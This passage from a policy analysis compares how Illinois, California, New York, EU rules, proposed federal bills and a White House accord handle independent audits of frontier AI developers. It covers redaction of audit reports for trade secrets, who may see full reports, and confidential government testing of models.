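- the developer's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- who carried out the audit, and how they handled conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and the report itself with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The grounds for redaction are the same as in California, and the developer must likewise explain its redactions in the published version. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

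Officials can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact the same material from the version they see. Another section exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from public records requests. The drafters therefore expected officials to obtain a full report sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, but didn't give them a clear right to one. This is a serious weakness, because a developer can protect a trade secret from competitors without hiding it from the attorney general.

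The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A summary that presented an unfavorable audit as favorable could break this rule. But the auditor may be the only outsider who knows that the summary is misleading, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. The Act should let auditors report such a summary to the state.

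AVERI, the auditor in the Gemini pilot, endorsed the bill. MINT reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI thinks laws like this one require audits to be secure and private without explaining how. Secure enclaves are one possible method, but an audit of whether staff followed a safety framework will also need interviews and internal documents.

A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Developers can release several models in a year, so these assessments would catch some problems sooner than an annual audit. They would also examine the risks directly, not just whether the company followed its own rules.

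### Should trade secrets count?

The laws use different words for the commercial material that a developer may remove.

| Law or code | Commercial material that may be removed | Who gets the full text | Who gets the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Confidential information | European Commission and a national regulator | The same officials |
| EU Code of Practice | Sensitive commercial information | AI Office | The code doesn't require any for the public summary |
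| California's SB 53 (New York's amended act is similar) | Trade secrets | Nobody automatically | The public |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Trade secrets | The auditor and the developer; officials have no clear right to it | The public |

Lawmakers have good reasons to protect trade secrets. A developer that expects competitors to read a document will probably put less in it, which leaves less for an auditor to check. American lawmakers also have a constitutional reason. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that promises to keep such data secret and then discloses it may have to pay compensation. A law with no exception for trade secrets could therefore lead to years of litigation.

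One argument for allowing removals only for security reasons is that removing a working attack makes the public safer, while removing a commercially sensitive figure, such as the computing power used for training, mainly benefits the developer. Outside experts can also check security claims more easily than commercial ones. A chemist can judge whether a passage would help someone make a weapon, but often only the company knows what a fact is worth to its competitors.

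A rule that let developers withhold information only on security grounds would give them a reason to relabel commercial secrets as security risks. Sometimes they would be right, since a training method might help a hostile government build a dangerous model. So someone would still need to check the labels under this narrower rule.

An exception for trade secrets seems reasonable if it is narrow and officials can read the full text. The European rules let officials read the full text but use broader terms for what can be withheld. The American rules use the narrower term and make developers explain removals to the public, but don't guarantee that officials can check the explanation. In Illinois, for example, the chatbot developer could label its two-week dispute a trade secret, and the officials reading the edited report might not find out.

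Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by listing what has to be public. New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. City rules require the summary to include the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates at which the tool selects or scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. None of this reveals how the tool works. A law on frontier models could similarly require the name of the model, the number of test questions, the overall score, and the date of any repair.

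### Federal bills

Several proposals were before Congress, but none had become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

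Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as one of three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The three bills would give the evidence to different parties. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release.

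Government evaluators could examine the original evidence rather than a report the company had edited. That would solve the main problem with the Illinois law, but the public might learn no more than it does now unless the evaluators had to publish their findings. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

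If Illinois finds that federal rules on incident reports and audits are at least as strict as its own, a developer can choose to follow the federal rules instead. The Illinois act doesn't require the federal rules to make as much information public, so a future federal scheme with thorough but confidential audits might replace public reports in Illinois.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

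1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. It does not rule out later laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

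Under these terms, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. Mascellino's account mentions no public version and no copy for a regulator, so the accord has no rules on what a company may remove. Unlike most readers of a public report, a board committee can order repairs, but its members also have a duty to the company.

Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, a conflict that the Digital Services Act's 12-month rule would prevent.

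Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors could therefore start about a year before the first Illinois audits, but the short deadline leaves little time to negotiate what they may publish.

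### Secret government tests

The federal government also tests models itself. The measures in Trump's executive order of 2 June include classified benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's database entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and the administration has kept that framework confidential.

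Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to publish the White House AI framework. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not publish it. A public records request may not help much, because federal law exempts classified material and confidential business information.

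Like other auditors, the government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. Publishing the exact score that causes concern might also encourage developers to aim just below it.

These reasons don't apply to the whole framework. The government could say which models it reviews, how long a review takes, which officials decide and how a company can appeal, without revealing any questions. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, officials are already using the framework to influence which models reach the market. The government has also made Anthropic withdraw a model because of its cyberattack abilities. Unless the government publishes its procedure and general criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it treats other developers the same way.
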